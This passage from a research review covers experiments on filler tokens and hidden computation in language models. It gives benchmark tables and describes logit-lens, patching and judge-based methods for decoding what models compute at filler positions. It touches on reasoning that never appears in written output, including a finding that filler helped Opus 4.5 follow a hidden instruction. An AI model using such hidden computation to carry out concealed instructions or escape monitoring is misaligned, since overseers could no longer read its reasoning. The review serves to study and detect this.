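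Qwen got better at arithmetic, but it improved just as much without filler. Baherwani and colleagues consider this unsurprising because the useful computation happened in Opus 4.5's hidden states. A count from 1 to 100 reveals none of that computation, so Qwen had nothing to learn from copying the count.

Reinforcement learning avoids that problem because it reinforces the model's own successful attempts. In this experiment, the model wrote filler and then an answer, and received a reward if the answer was exactly right. It could choose among 17 kinds of filler or invent its own, and the prompt said it could encode reasoning in its choice. The filler earned no direct reward, but the training updates could still change what the network computed at the filler positions.

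On four-digit multiplication, the model developed a strong preference for the NATO alphabet (alpha, bravo, charlie), colours and fruits within about 30 updates. On longer arithmetic expressions, its preferences were still shifting late in training.

These preferences brought little benefit. With eight attempts at each multiplication, self-chosen filler raised by 1.07 percentage points the share of problems the model solved at least once, compared with answering without filler. Accuracy on a single attempt barely changed. More varied guesses alone could produce this pattern. Baherwani and colleagues speculate that the model instead explores several candidate answers within one forward pass, but they have no direct evidence.

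After 114 updates on multiplication, accuracy without filler or worked examples had risen from 42.0% to 66.5%. NATO words used as filler raised accuracy by 2.9 points before training but lowered it by 1.7 points afterwards, even though they were among the kinds of filler the model had become more likely to write. A model's choice of filler is evidently a poor guide to what improves its accuracy. In a larger test on 10,000 problems, a trained model scored 73.62% with random numbers as filler and 73.19% with none, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

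A likely reason is that the model earned the same reward whether it got better at using filler or at multiplication in general, and the second may have been easier to learn. Rewarding the difference between answers with and without filler would be a more direct test. The run was also short, with 114 updates of 32 problems each (about 3,600 problems in total) and 32 attempts per problem.

### Would ordinary training produce the skill?

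These failures are evidence against models learning to use filler tokens late in training, whether from examples or from rewards for correct answers. They are weaker evidence about pretraining, where prediction errors at later tokens also adjust how the network computes hidden states at earlier ones. When a token is easy to predict, the network has spare capacity that it can learn to use to prepare for harder tokens ahead. Pfau and colleagues cite studies that found hidden states help predict tokens several places later.

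A large language model therefore starts with some practice at this kind of work, unlike the 34-million-parameter model, which started from random weights. Pfau and colleagues warned against assuming that larger models would share the limitations of 2024 models. Some large models have since performed better with filler, and Baherwani and colleagues attribute this to a capability that arose without specific training.

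The results on gradual deletion suggest another route to hidden computation, without filler. Ramji and colleagues list several published methods that use reinforcement learning to reward shorter reasoning. Like Deng and colleagues' procedure, these methods push a model to leave out steps while still getting the answer right. Huang and colleagues point to recent experiments in which models wrote much shorter reasoning after learning from their own outputs, and suggest that these models may also have been learning to do steps without writing them out.

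Reasoning may also get shorter just because it becomes less repetitive. But if models do absorb steps, training meant only to save money would move part of the reasoning out of the text. The number of layers limits how many steps a model can absorb, which may be why GPT-2 Small never absorbed all of its steps for 11-digit numbers.

### What developers would save

A developer could also deliberately train a model to do hidden computation, because written reasoning takes a lot of compute. GPT-2 Small answered 9-digit multiplications 11 times faster when it didn't write out its working, and almost as accurately.

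Filler that the developer inserts is a cheaper way to add computation, because the model can read it all at once. Memory speed usually limits how fast a model can write, while arithmetic speed usually limits how fast it can read. Baherwani and colleagues point out that chips have been improving faster at arithmetic than at moving data, so this advantage should grow. The savings depend on how many requests a company's servers handle together, how long the prompts are and how the company runs the model.

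Pause tokens add almost no parameters. In Goyal and colleagues' larger model, which has a billion parameters, the new token added 1,024. They argue that getting the same gains by adding layers or attention heads would take far more parameters and more computation per answer.

Most of the expense of using pauses comes from training, and Goyal and colleagues name the expense of pretraining with them as the main obstacle to wider use. This matters less to a company that is about to pretrain a model anyway. In Goyal and colleagues' runs, pauses took up a tenth of a fixed token budget, so the models trained on a tenth less real text.

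Hidden computation would also protect a developer from imitators. Competitors can train their own models on a leading model's written reasoning, but Baherwani and colleagues note that this doesn't work for reasoning that never appears in the output. For example, their own attempt to teach Qwen from Opus 4.5's filler failed.

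## Tests of filler tokens on released models

Training a model to use filler tokens is difficult, but some released models benefit from them without that training. The first tests for this effect, in 2023, found almost no sign of it. By the end of 2025, researchers could easily measure it in several companies' models. It is harder to establish whether the models do useful computation at the extra positions or whether the filler just prompts them to answer differently.

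### The null results of 2023

In 2023, Lanham and colleagues replaced the written reasoning of commercial models with rows of dots and saw no benefit, according to Brauer and colleagues. The same year, Sachan at Redwood Research asked models to write filler, such as the alphabet or a count, before they answered. Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 did no better with filler, and they often got the filler itself wrong, for example by skipping a number when counting to 20.

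GPT-3 models of several sizes gained nothing from filler either. Sachan could measure the probability these models gave to the right answer, which can reveal smaller changes than accuracy does. Sachan took the questions from a collection of hard reasoning puzzles, but later thought this was probably a mistake, because the puzzles mostly need steps in sequence, which filler can't add.

GPT-4 was the exception, with its accuracy on GSM8K's school maths problems rising by about ten points. A second prompt gave a similar result, but three other maths tasks showed little or no improvement. Nobody had a good explanation for the difference. One suggestion was that the odd-looking text shifted GPT-4 away from behaviour learned late in training, in which case the improvement wouldn't require any computation at the extra positions.

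### Forcing an immediate answer

In December 2025, Greenblatt (2025) tested 21 models in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, and the result changed researchers' minds. Such a test has to stop the model from reasoning in words, because even a few written steps could help far more than filler does. Greenblatt told the models to reply with only a number and showed them ten example problems with answers but no working. For Anthropic's models, Greenblatt also started the reply with "Answer:", so that the model's next token had to begin the answer. Other companies' models didn't allow this, so Greenblatt put "Answer:" at the end of the user's message instead.

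In the filler condition, a line after the problem counted from 1 to a number such as 300. The instructions explained that the count was there to give the model extra space to process the problem. In another condition, the prompt repeated the problem several times. The repeats aren't strictly filler, because their words have content, but they add no new information. They let the model reread the start of the problem with information about the end, which is impossible on a first reading because the computation at each position can't use later positions.

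Greenblatt built two sets of problems. The first consists of arithmetic expressions with five to seven operations, such as (77 − −56) − (−65 − (((−35 × 23) // 30) × −68)), where // means divide and round down. The answer is 2,034. A model can work out the first bracket separately, but it has to do the other five operations in sequence. Filler is poorly suited to these problems because it adds no layers.

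The second set has 907 mostly easy competition problems, about two thirds of them from an American contest for middle schools. One problem is to count the ways to handcuff an octopus's eight tentacles in pairs (the answer is 105). Claude Opus 4.5 solved it immediately when the prompt contained five copies of the problem, but failed to count the three-digit palindromes that are multiples of 11.

Greenblatt rejected better-known competition problems because Opus 4.5 seemed to have memorised the answers. It answered 80–90% of the problems immediately and did as well on the hard ones as on the easy ones. On the new set, accuracy fell smoothly as difficulty rose. Some memorised answers may remain, but they would raise the scores both with and without filler, so the difference between the two scores is more reliable than either score.

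### Which models gained

Counting to 300 raised Opus 4.5's accuracy on the competition problems from 45.2% to 51.0%. Greenblatt compared the two conditions problem by problem, and chance alone would produce a difference this large less than once in a million tests.

| Model | At once | Counting to 300 | Five copies of the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.2% | 51.0% | 51.2% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 37.0% | 44.0% | 42.3% |
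| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 35.1% | 38.0% | 39.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39.4% | 46.1% | 46.9% |
| Qwen3-235B | 31.6% | 32.7% | 35.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 28.2% | 30.4% | 29.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 27.0% | 29.1% | 31.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 24.5% | 24.8% | 25.6% |
| GPT-4 | 16.6% | 16.9% | 16.5% |

Counting helped about as much as repeats in the models that were best at answering immediately. Some weaker models, such as Qwen3-235B, showed a clear gain only from repeats. GPT-4 gained from neither, on these problems or on the arithmetic. Its results don't support the 2023 finding on GSM8K, but they don't refute it either, because in that test GPT-4 wrote the filler itself and the problems were different.

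The effects were usually larger on arithmetic. Opus 4.5's score rose from 46.8% to 58.7% with a count to 100 as filler, and to 59.8% with ten copies of the problem. GPT-5.2's score rose from 25.0% to 33.3% when the problem was repeated, but only to 26.2% with counting, an increase that could be due to chance.

Filler raised Gemini 3 Pro's score on the competition problems from 46.1% to 53.3% but lowered its arithmetic score from 53.2% to 31.8%. Ten copies of the problem, by contrast, raised the arithmetic score to 68.3%. Users can't turn off this model's reasoning, so Greenblatt marked any reply that came with reasoning as wrong. Gemini models reason much more often under some prompts than others, so the drop may reflect more disqualified replies rather than worse arithmetic.

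Most of the benefit comes from the first few dozen numbers. On arithmetic, counting to 30 raised Opus 4.5's score from 46.8% to 56.5%. Counting to 100 added two more points, but counting to 1,000 lowered the score to 55.5%. On the competition problems, the score rose up to a count of 1,000 and was slightly lower at 3,000.

The oldest model with a measurable gain was Claude 3 Opus, released in early 2024, which went from 19.2% to 21.9% with five copies of the problem. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a few months newer, went from 20.9% to 26.1%. Greenblatt has no counting results for these two models, but their gains show that models already benefited from repeats well over a year before this test.

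To compare models with very different scores, Greenblatt had Opus 4.5 estimate how long each problem would take a strong high-school competitor, then used those times to estimate how long a problem each model could manage. Above some level of ability, repeating the problem let a model handle problems about 1.3 times as long. The effect of filler tokens grew more gradually with ability and levelled off at about the same size. These figures are rough because they depend on Opus 4.5's estimates of solving times.

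Greenblatt also warns that filler might help only with arithmetic. Even a problem that people find hard for other reasons usually ends with some calculation, and a model may fail at that calculation.

### Looking up one fact to find another

Greenblatt's follow-up about ten days later, *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* (2026), used questions in which the model must recall one fact to know which fact to recall next. Each recall is called a hop. One two-hop question is "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" Tesla died at 86, and element 86 is radon. A three-hop question asks for the state flower of the Nth state to join the US, where N is Pushkin's age at death. Pushkin died at 37, the 37th state was Nebraska, and its flower is the goldenrod.

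| Model | Two hops, at once | Two hops, with filler | Three hops, at once | Three hops, with filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 60% | 18% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 17% | 31% | 5% | 7% |

Greenblatt designed the questions so that always giving the most common answer would score below 5%. On four-hop questions, every model scored at or near the level of guessing.

Gemini's scores depend on the same workaround as before, and there is a small chance that the model sometimes reasoned in text the interface didn't return. Opus 4 doesn't have this problem, and its two-hop score rose by just as many points.

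These results conflict with the report from the forum commenter, who may have tested weaker models, that dots didn't help with questions such as "When was Obama's wife born?" The gains are still puzzling, because the second lookup needs the result of the first and filler adds no layers. Perhaps the extra positions let the model finish the first lookup in an earlier layer, but we can't tell from accuracy scores alone whether this happens.

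Other questions required adding up several facts, which a model can look up in parallel. Models did better on these than on chains with the same number of facts, though the difference was smaller than Greenblatt had expected. Filler tokens also improved performance on these sums.

The most striking result was on a 2023 forecasting question by the researcher Leo Gao. The task was to name the element whose atomic number is Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube (76 + 6 = 82, which is lead). Gao expected models to keep struggling with such combinations. Gemini 3 Pro answered correctly 20% of the time without filler and 80% of the time with it, while Opus 4 and Opus 4.5 each failed all 128 attempts. The question is somewhat easier than most of its kind, and Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on a set of similar questions was 36%, even with filler.

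### Thirteen models on two tasks

In July 2026 Baherwani and colleagues published a wider comparison. They placed the filler, a count from 1 to 100, in the model's reply rather than the user's message. They gave each model ten solved examples, then tested it on 1,000 arithmetic expressions like Greenblatt's and 1,000 multiplications of four-digit numbers. They chose four-digit numbers because most models can multiply three-digit numbers immediately and five-digit numbers were too hard.

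| Model | Arithmetic, at once | With filler | Multiplication, at once | With filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6* | 61.7% | 91.7% | 65.7% | 72.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8% | 57.0% | 71.8% | 81.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31.5% | 40.2% | 61.0% | 65.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0% | 61.7% | 96.0% | 97.0% |
| GPT-5.2* | 23.2% | 26.2% | 33.2% | 30.9% |
| GPT-5.5* | 99.8% | 99.9% | 98.5% | 100.0% |
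| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5% | 32.7% | 70.6% | 77.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 23.4% | 22.8% | 92.0% | 95.1% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 13.6% | 14.1% | 77.0% | 82.7% |
| GLM-4.7 | 12.4% | 12.6% | 31.5% | 35.8% |
| GLM-5 | 11.9% | 13.4% | 42.2% | 39.2% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 18.9% | 16.0% | 99.3% | 99.2% |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.0% | 9.7% | 69.6% | 69.2% |

*The test couldn't supply the start of these models' replies.

Opus 4.5 gained 11.2 points on arithmetic, almost the same as the 11.9 in Greenblatt's test, even though the filler was in a different part of the conversation. Counting again gave GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-235B little or no gain on arithmetic. This agreement between separate studies is better evidence than the significance of any one result.

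The open models in the table showed clear gains only on multiplication. That fits the theory, because a model can compute the partial products in parallel. But Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 gained more on arithmetic, where most steps depend on the one before, so the gain can't depend only on how much of a task can be done in parallel.

GPT-5.5 scored 99.8% on arithmetic and 98.5% on multiplication without filler, which left almost no room for improvement. Tests of newer models will need harder problems, since Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* finds that the length of tasks models can do without written reasoning doubles about every year. On a third task, counting the variables in a short piece of code, most frontier models had nearly perfect scores without filler. Qwen3-235B did not, and every kind of filler that Baherwani and colleagues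 tried raised its score.

Opus 4.6's gain of 30 points on arithmetic is the largest number in the table but among the least reliable. The researchers couldn't control the start of the reply, so they couldn't stop the model from writing out its working, and they discarded the replies in which it did. Models write out their working more often on hard problems, so the remaining replies are mostly for easy ones, and the score rises even if filler does nothing.

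The margins of error suggest that the scores cover only about 400 of the 1,000 arithmetic problems without filler and about 80 with it, so the two scores describe different sets of problems. The resulting bias can be large. When Opus 4.5 had to write the count itself, it also wrote out its working in 61% of its replies and scored 67.4% on the rest. When the test supplied the start of the answer, the model almost never wrote out its working, and it scored 57–58%. Opus 4.6's seven-point gain on multiplication is more reliable, because the margins of error there fit a nearly complete sample.

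Baherwani and colleagues also found that filler tokens helped Opus 4.5 follow a hidden instruction that depended on a simple property of the answer, without making it worse at the multiplication it was openly doing.

### Equations and facts in open models

Brauer and colleagues found that filler also matters for open models, despite those models' weak results on arithmetic. They gave DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 shorter problems with one or two intermediate results. In the simplest, the models had to add a number to a fact, such as 93 to the age at which Mozart died. In others, they had to add two atomic numbers, or give one letter in the name of a capital city or an element.

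The last task was a small system of equations. For example, the model might be given bec = 50 and cad = 2bec − 21, along with several irrelevant variables, and have to find 2cad − 29. Starting from 50, it has to compute 100, 79, 158 and finally 129. All the numbers it needs are in the prompt, so it doesn't have to recall any facts.

| Task | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 | Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fact plus a number | 54% → 72% | – | – |
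| Sum of two facts | 21% → 24% | 27% → 36% | 39% → 48% |
| Letter of a name | 61% → 70% | 69% → 75% | – |
| System of equations | 31% → 61% | 18% → 36% | 31% → 46% |

(Kimi K2 had an easier version of the equations, because it rarely solved the original ones.)

Brauer and colleagues left out facts that a model couldn't reliably recall when asked directly, so most failures on the sums and letters should come from trouble combining or using the facts. On the sum of two facts, counting as filler turned 135 of DeepSeek V3's 1,500 answers from wrong to right. The model's overall score rose by only about three points, so the filler must also have turned dozens of right answers wrong.

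DeepSeek V3's accuracy nearly doubled on the equations but rose only from 16.7% to 18.0% in Greenblatt's arithmetic test. The order of the text may be part of the reason. In the equation problems, the definitions come before the question, so the model can't pick out the relevant ones until the end. The filler positions come after the question and can attend to all the preceding text. Everything in the arithmetic problems is relevant, so the model can start on the inner brackets as it reads.

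Filler also helps when the model writes it itself. On the attempts where Kimi K2.5 wrote only filler, as instructed, its accuracy on the equations rose from 28.7% to 39.2% with 25 dots and to 45.8% when it counted to 25. Baherwani and colleagues had Opus 4.5 write the word "pause" repeatedly, which raised its multiplication score by 10.2 points, compared with 8.9 when they supplied the same words. The difference is within the margin of error, as expected, since the model had no choice about which words to write.

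### Does filler give the model room, or only a cue?

Filler tokens might improve a model's answers even if the model computes nothing useful at the extra positions. Language models are sensitive to a prompt's format, and a row of numbers after a question might be a cue that the question is difficult or that a correct answer is likely to follow. If this were the whole explanation, the improvement would provide little evidence about hidden reasoning.

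After a reader raised this objection, Greenblatt changed the wording of the prompt and tested Opus 4.5 on the competition problems again.

| What the prompt contained | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No filler | 45.2% |
| Counting to 300, described as extra space to process the problem | 51.1% |
| Counting to 300, with no explanation | 50.4% |
| Counting to 300, described as a distraction | 51.1% |
| The explanation about extra space, but no filler | 45.8% |

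The explanation made almost no difference, and telling the model to expect filler had no effect when none followed. This rules out the instructions as the cue, at least for this model, but the numbers could still be a cue.

Moving the filler is a better test of that possibility. A cue should work to some extent wherever it appears, but filler before the question can't help the model compute the answer, because the question isn't available at those positions. When Baherwani and colleagues put the word "pause" after the question, Opus 4.5's multiplication score rose from 71.8% to 80.7%. With the same filler before the question, the score was 73.4%, within the margin of error of the score without filler. On arithmetic, the scores were 45.8% with no filler, 52.5% with filler after the question and 44.2% with filler before it. Brauer and colleagues found the same contrast in open models. A cue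 could explain these results only if it worked after the question but had no effect just before it, which would be unusual.

The benefit of filler can depend on what it contains, though, as well as on how many positions it adds. The kind of filler made little difference for Opus 4.5 on the competition problems, where counting, dots and the dummy text "lorem ipsum" all gave 50–51%. DeepSeek V3 did equally well with dots, counting and the alphabet on the task with one fact, but it scored about ten points lower when the numbers or letters were scrambled, even though scrambling doesn't change the number of positions. The model may have to use more of its computation to handle text it can't predict, but nobody has tested this explanation.

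Results for Qwen3-235B are harder to explain by extra room for computation alone. Baherwani and colleagues tested the model on multiplication with 17 kinds of filler, including prime numbers, fruits, US states and the digits of pi. When the prompt contained no solved examples, random numbers and the digits of pi were among the most harmful kinds. With five or ten examples, the ranking flipped, and the most harmful kinds gave the best results. The number of filler tokens was about the same throughout, so the difference must come from what the tokens are and what precedes them. Without examples, the model may treat random digits after a multiplication as part of the problem. Examples show it that a short answer follows the digits and that it can ignore them.

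The gains on this model are also small. With ten examples and 100 filler tokens, 12 of the 17 kinds of filler helped, and the average change was less than one point. Some kinds would appear to help by chance in a comparison of that size, so Baherwani and colleagues put more weight on recurring patterns than on any single result. In one setting with no examples, the gain remained when they blocked the filler positions from attending to the question, so it can't have come from computation on the question at those positions.

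Filler can change how a model behaves, sometimes for the worse. Qwen3.5-397B scored 90.6% on multiplication when Baherwani and colleagues ran it on their own machines, but lists of animals, fruits or colours reduced its score to almost zero because it gave very long replies instead of short answers. Some other filler might likewise switch a model into a better way of answering.

Repeating the problem and adding a count to 300 both raised Opus 4.5 to about 51%. If the added text worked as a cue, these two very different texts would have to be equally good cues. Extra room for computation is a simpler explanation, since both texts add positions where the model can use the whole problem.

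But repeating the question can also stand in for giving examples, and that effect looks more like a cue. On questions that asked for the sum of two facts, Opus 4.5 scored 64.7% with neither examples nor repeats. Greenblatt found that five copies of the question raised the score to 84.7% without examples, and that adding ten examples raised it only to 85.7%. Greenblatt has no explanation for this. The main tests of filler on closed models all included at least ten examples both with and without filler, which should remove most of this kind of benefit from their results.

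The evidence favours extra computation as the explanation for Opus 4.5's gain, because the gain depends on where the filler is and hardly at all on how the prompt describes it. Qwen3-235B's gain is small, and much of it may come from a cue or some side effect of the added positions.

Even if the model does useful computation at the filler positions, these tests don't show what it computes. Greenblatt first called the effect very basic metacognition, because the model seems to choose what to compute at positions that don't call for anything in particular. A commenter suggested a less sophisticated explanation, that the model does better because it attempts the same problem several times. Greenblatt agreed that this could be right and that "metacognition" was a poor word choice.

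### How much less filler helps than written reasoning

On the competition problems, Opus 4.5 scored 45.2% when it answered immediately, 51.0% with filler and 90.6% when it could write up to 12,000 tokens of reasoning. Filler gave about an eighth of the gain from written reasoning. More filler wouldn't close the gap, since the model did no better when it counted to 3,000 than when it counted to 300.

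In *Thinking to recall*, Gekhman and Herzig (2026) gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash questions about single facts, such as the year Mary Engle Pennington entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame. They then replaced the model's reasoning with the phrase "Let me think", repeated to the same length. The model recalled more facts with this dummy text than with reasoning switched off, but fewer than with its own reasoning. Longer dummy text brought diminishing returns and never matched real reasoning.

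The study gave the dummy text to a model with its reasoning mode on and compared the results with those from reasoning switched off, so some of the gain may come from the mode rather than the extra tokens. It also counted a question as solved if any of up to 100 answers was right, which measures whether the model can produce the right answer at all rather than how often its first answer is correct.

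The comparison between dummy text and real reasoning doesn't have that problem, since the mode was on for both. To find out what the real reasoning added, Gekhman and Herzig extracted the facts the model had mentioned, removed any statement of the answer, and gave the model only that short list. The list recovered most of the benefit. Without reasoning, for example, the model failed to name the tenth king of Nepal, but it succeeded after listing the first nine.

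Answering a question about one fact doesn't take a long chain of dependent steps, so the limit on layers shouldn't make it necessary for a model to write anything first. Writing still helped more than the same number of empty tokens, because the related facts the model wrote made the right one easier to recall.

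## What happens inside the model at filler positions

Accuracy scores show whether filler helps a model, but not what the model computes at the extra positions. To find that out, researchers have to examine the hidden states there, which outside researchers can do only with models whose weights they can download. Brauer and colleagues examined DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 and found readable intermediate results at the filler positions. Baherwani and colleagues examined Qwen3-235B and got mixed results, including a gain that can't come from the model working on the question at those positions.

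In one question, Brauer and colleagues ask the model to add the atomic numbers of tungsten (74) and carbon (6), which gives 80. The prompt contains five solved examples, the question, the label "Filler:", a row of dots and the label "Answer:". The measurements are averages over many questions, so they show what usually happens with such sums rather than what happens with this one.

### From the question to the dots to the answer

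Researchers can record how a position divides its attention at each layer, then add up the shares that go to each part of the prompt. Brauer and colleagues did this for DeepSeek V3 on a simpler task, in which the model adds one fact to a given number.

The position that produces the answer puts 70–90% of its attention on the instructions and the solved examples, with or without filler. Without filler, the question's share peaks at 15.8%, at layer 40. With ten dots, its share at that layer drops to 3–4%, and the dots receive 13%. In the middle layers, the dots put 5–12% of their attention on the question, and later dots also attend to earlier ones. In the tungsten sum, then, much of the information about the two elements probably reaches the answer position through the dots instead of directly from the question.

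Attention shares show where a position reads from, but not what information it gets there or whether the answer depends on that information. The dots might receive attention just because they are close to the answer.

### Reading numbers out of hidden states

The logit lens takes the step that normally turns the final hidden state into next-token scores and applies it to a hidden state from an earlier layer. If "74" scores higher than any other number at a filler dot, the hidden state there probably contains 74.

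When given ten filler dots, DeepSeek V3 correctly added two atomic numbers in 244 of 1,000 problems. For those 244 problems, Brauer and colleagues looked for the position and layer where each number was easiest to read.

| Number | Easiest place to read it | Layer | How often it was the top number |
|---|---|---|---|
| First atomic number (74 in the example) | The label "Filler:" | 50 | 78.7% |
| Second atomic number (6) | One of the dots | 51 | 57.8% |
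| Sum (80) | The position that produces the answer | 59 | 88.5% |

The first atomic number appears early in the filler region and the second appears later, but the model processes all these positions in parallel, so their order in the text does not show the order of computation. That order is visible across the model's 61 layers, where the two atomic numbers peak at almost the same layer and the sum appears at the end.

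Without filler, the two atomic numbers are only weakly readable at the answer position and aren't clearly separated. The filler seems to give each number its own place.

When the model gets the sum wrong, the two atomic numbers are still present at the filler positions, but the correct sum is usually missing. Brauer and colleagues found the correct sum among the ten strongest numbers, across all filler positions combined, in 54% of right answers and 15% of wrong ones. They conclude that the model recalls both facts and then fails to add them. The missing sum is partly expected, since a model about to give a wrong answer is unlikely to have the right one in its last layers. The presence of 74 and 6 is more informative because it shows that the error comes after the recall.

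On questions about capital cities, the models sometimes fail at an earlier step, apparently because they never recall the city. When DeepSeek V3 had to give a letter from a capital's name, the name was among the two strongest words in 58% of right answers and 48% of wrong ones. For Kimi K2, the figures were 58% and 42%.

The same method shows how filler differs from written working. In the system of equations where the model has to get from 50 to 100, 79, 158 and then 129, a model with no filler forms these values at the answer position, with the earlier values in lower layers. With 25 dots, the values appear in the same order up the layers, but spread across the dots. With written working, each value appears just before the position where the model writes it. This fits the theory that dots add width but no depth, although Brauer and colleagues caution that they compared the patterns by eye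 and on only one task.

It doesn't explain why filler helps with questions in which one fact leads to the next. Brauer and colleagues cite Biran and colleagues, who found that models work out the first fact in early layers and look up the second in later ones. Copying a hidden state from a later layer back into an earlier one corrected up to 66% of the wrong answers, so many failures seem to happen because the model works out the first fact too late to look up the second. Dots can't move a result from a later layer to an earlier one, and the readings don't show whether dots help the model find the first fact at an earlier layer.

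### Swapping the dots between two questions

A number can be readable in a hidden state without affecting the answer, so researchers use activation patching to test for an effect. They run the model on two prompts, copy some hidden states from the first run (the donor) into the second (the target), and check whether the target's output changes.

Brauer and colleagues used a version that copies the KV cache, the stored keys and values that later positions attend to. They replaced the keys and values at the filler positions in every layer, which replaced all the information the answer position could get from the filler. They left the target's question unchanged.

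The experiment used 500 pairs of questions that added the same number to different facts. For example, the target question might ask for Mozart's age at death plus 93, which is 128, and the donor question for Pushkin's age at death plus 93, which is 130. Transplanting 100 dots raised the donor's answer from about 96th to about 11th among the tokens the model might output next. In 13% of cases, the model answered the target question with the donor's answer.

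For sums of two atomic numbers, they could test individual positions. If the target is tungsten plus carbon, the donor could be gold plus carbon, or 79 + 6 = 85. Carbon is the same in both, so any move towards 85 must come from the first number. The prompts had 53 filler positions, counting the 50 dots and the labels. At 12 of these positions, the first number had been the top number in the logit lens in more than 15% of examples.

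| Question type | Transplanted positions | Starting rank of donor's answer | Places gained | Donor's answer given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fact plus a number | All filler | 96 | 85 | 13% |
| System of equations | All filler | 236 | 221 | 6.4% |
| Two facts, first one changed | All 53 | 88 | 70 | 7.4% |
| Two facts, first one changed | The 12 that encode the first number | 88 | 65 | 4.4% |
| Two facts, first one changed | The other 41 | 88 | 12 | 0% |

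The 12 positions produced 93% of the effect of the whole filler. For the second number, 16 positions produced 85%. The logit lens therefore finds numbers where the model uses them, which is good evidence that its readings aren't an artefact.

Full swaps are rare, perhaps because the answer position can still attend to the original question, which contains the word "tungsten". On the equations, the transplant changed the target's answer 35% of the time, mostly to something other than the donor's answer. The model clearly draws on the filler for its answer, but also on other positions.

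The test also doesn't show that these stored numbers are the reason filler improves accuracy. DeepSeek V3 gained only about three points from filler on sums of two facts, though its filler plainly contained both numbers. The filler may mostly hold numbers the model would otherwise have worked out elsewhere.

### Decoding the dots without knowing the answer

To look for 74 in a hidden state, a researcher has to know that 74 is the number to look for. Somebody checking a model for hidden reasoning wouldn't know that, so Brauer and colleagues developed a decoding method that needs no labels and no training. It has four stages:

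1. Record the hidden state at every layer and every filler position.
2. Apply the logit lens in the upper half of the model, and subtract each token's average probability across all the examples. This plays down tokens that score highly whatever the question is, such as those that come from the prompt's formatting.
3. Add up what remains over all layers and positions, and keep the 50 highest-scoring tokens.
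4. Give this list to another language model, the judge, and ask what the first model was thinking about.

The judge has no access to the question or the model's answer. In one sample list, the top token is the Chinese word for boron, followed by "Neptune", "filler" and "93", with "5", "Np" and "uranium" a little further down. Boron is element 5 and neptunium (Np) is element 93, so a judge with some knowledge of chemistry can infer that the model was adding 5 and 93.

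Brauer and colleagues counted a success if the hidden value was among the top two tokens of the right type, or among the top two guesses of the judge, here Claude Sonnet 4.6. For sums of two facts, both numbers had to be in the top two. The results cover only questions that the models answered correctly.

| Task | Model | Without a judge | With a judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fact plus a number | DeepSeek V3 | 85% | 94% |
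| Sum of two facts | DeepSeek V3 | 35% | 82% |
| Sum of two facts | Kimi K2 | 74% | 90% |
| Letter of a name | DeepSeek V3 | 67% | 93% |
| Letter of a name | Kimi K2 | 62% | 90% |
| System of equations | DeepSeek V3 | 82% | 83% |

When the method failed to place either atomic number in the top two, their sum often appeared there instead. In the equations, the method was scored on the middle value, 79 in the example. The top five numbers included that value in 95% of cases, the next one (158) in 86% and the final answer in 65%, which means much of the chain was readable.

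The judge makes by far the biggest difference on DeepSeek V3's sums of two facts, where it raises recovery from 35% to 82%. A judge could do well by guessing, so Brauer and colleagues ran three controls. In the first, they gave the judge the token list from a different question, and it almost never named the right numbers, so it had been using information about the particular question.

Removing every token that wasn't a number lowered recovery on DeepSeek V3 to 36%, about the same as without a judge, so the judge relies on element names and fragments of names to pick out the right numbers. This explains why the judge adds almost nothing on the equations, which contain only meaningless variable names.

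Finally, they left the words in place but replaced the two correct numbers with random ones. Recovery fell to 39% for DeepSeek V3 and 28% for Kimi K2. Brauer and colleagues take this as evidence that the judge chooses among numbers in the list instead of producing them itself. But DeepSeek V3's 39% is far above zero and higher than its score without a judge. When the judge still recovered the correct numbers, it must have worked them out from the names of the elements. That still counts as reading the hidden states successfully, since one can tell what the model is working on from a list with both "tungsten" and "carbon" in it. However, the 82% figure overstates how often the numbers themselves are easy to read.

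The judge's instructions also helped, since they described a calculation and asked for exactly two numbers. When the hidden item was a city, telling the judge to look for a city raised its score by up to 13 points. Someone investigating an unfamiliar model might not know what kind of thing to ask for.

Other choices affected the results less. Brauer and colleagues ran most of the analysis on compressed copies of the models, but a higher-precision copy of DeepSeek V3 gave similar results. Kimi K2.5, a later model trained to reason in writing, also gave similar results. Both atomic numbers were the top two in 81% of its correct sums, measured without a judge.

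### When the filler can't see the question

Baherwani and colleagues looked inside Qwen3-235B to find out why some kinds of filler helped it more than others. The model's task was to count the variables in a piece of code. Animal names helped a lot, while Fibonacci numbers helped only a little.

They trained linear probes to predict the correct count from the average hidden state over the filler. A linear probe is a simple classifier that uses a weighted sum of the numbers in a hidden state. Training one requires examples with known answers, but a probe can find information that doesn't resemble any word, which the logit lens would miss. Guessing the count would be right 20% of the time.

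At layer 75, the probe reached 70% with animal names as filler, 55% with Fibonacci numbers, and 56% with no filler. The hidden states over the animal names therefore held more information about the answer, but the probe results don't show whether the model used it.

Baherwani and colleagues also patched hidden states from the animal names into runs with Fibonacci numbers, one layer at a time, to see how much of the accuracy gap this would close.

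| Layer patched | 0 | 10 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the gap closed | 95% | 93% | 114% | 79% | 54% | 40% | −13% |

They conclude that the benefit begins in early layers. The layer 0 figure is weaker evidence than it looks, however, because a hidden state at that point contains little except the token itself. Patching there is almost the same as replacing the Fibonacci numbers with animal names in the prompt, so it should close most of the gap whatever the mechanism. The decline at higher layers is more informative, because it suggests that by layer 70 the later positions have already received the information they use from the filler.

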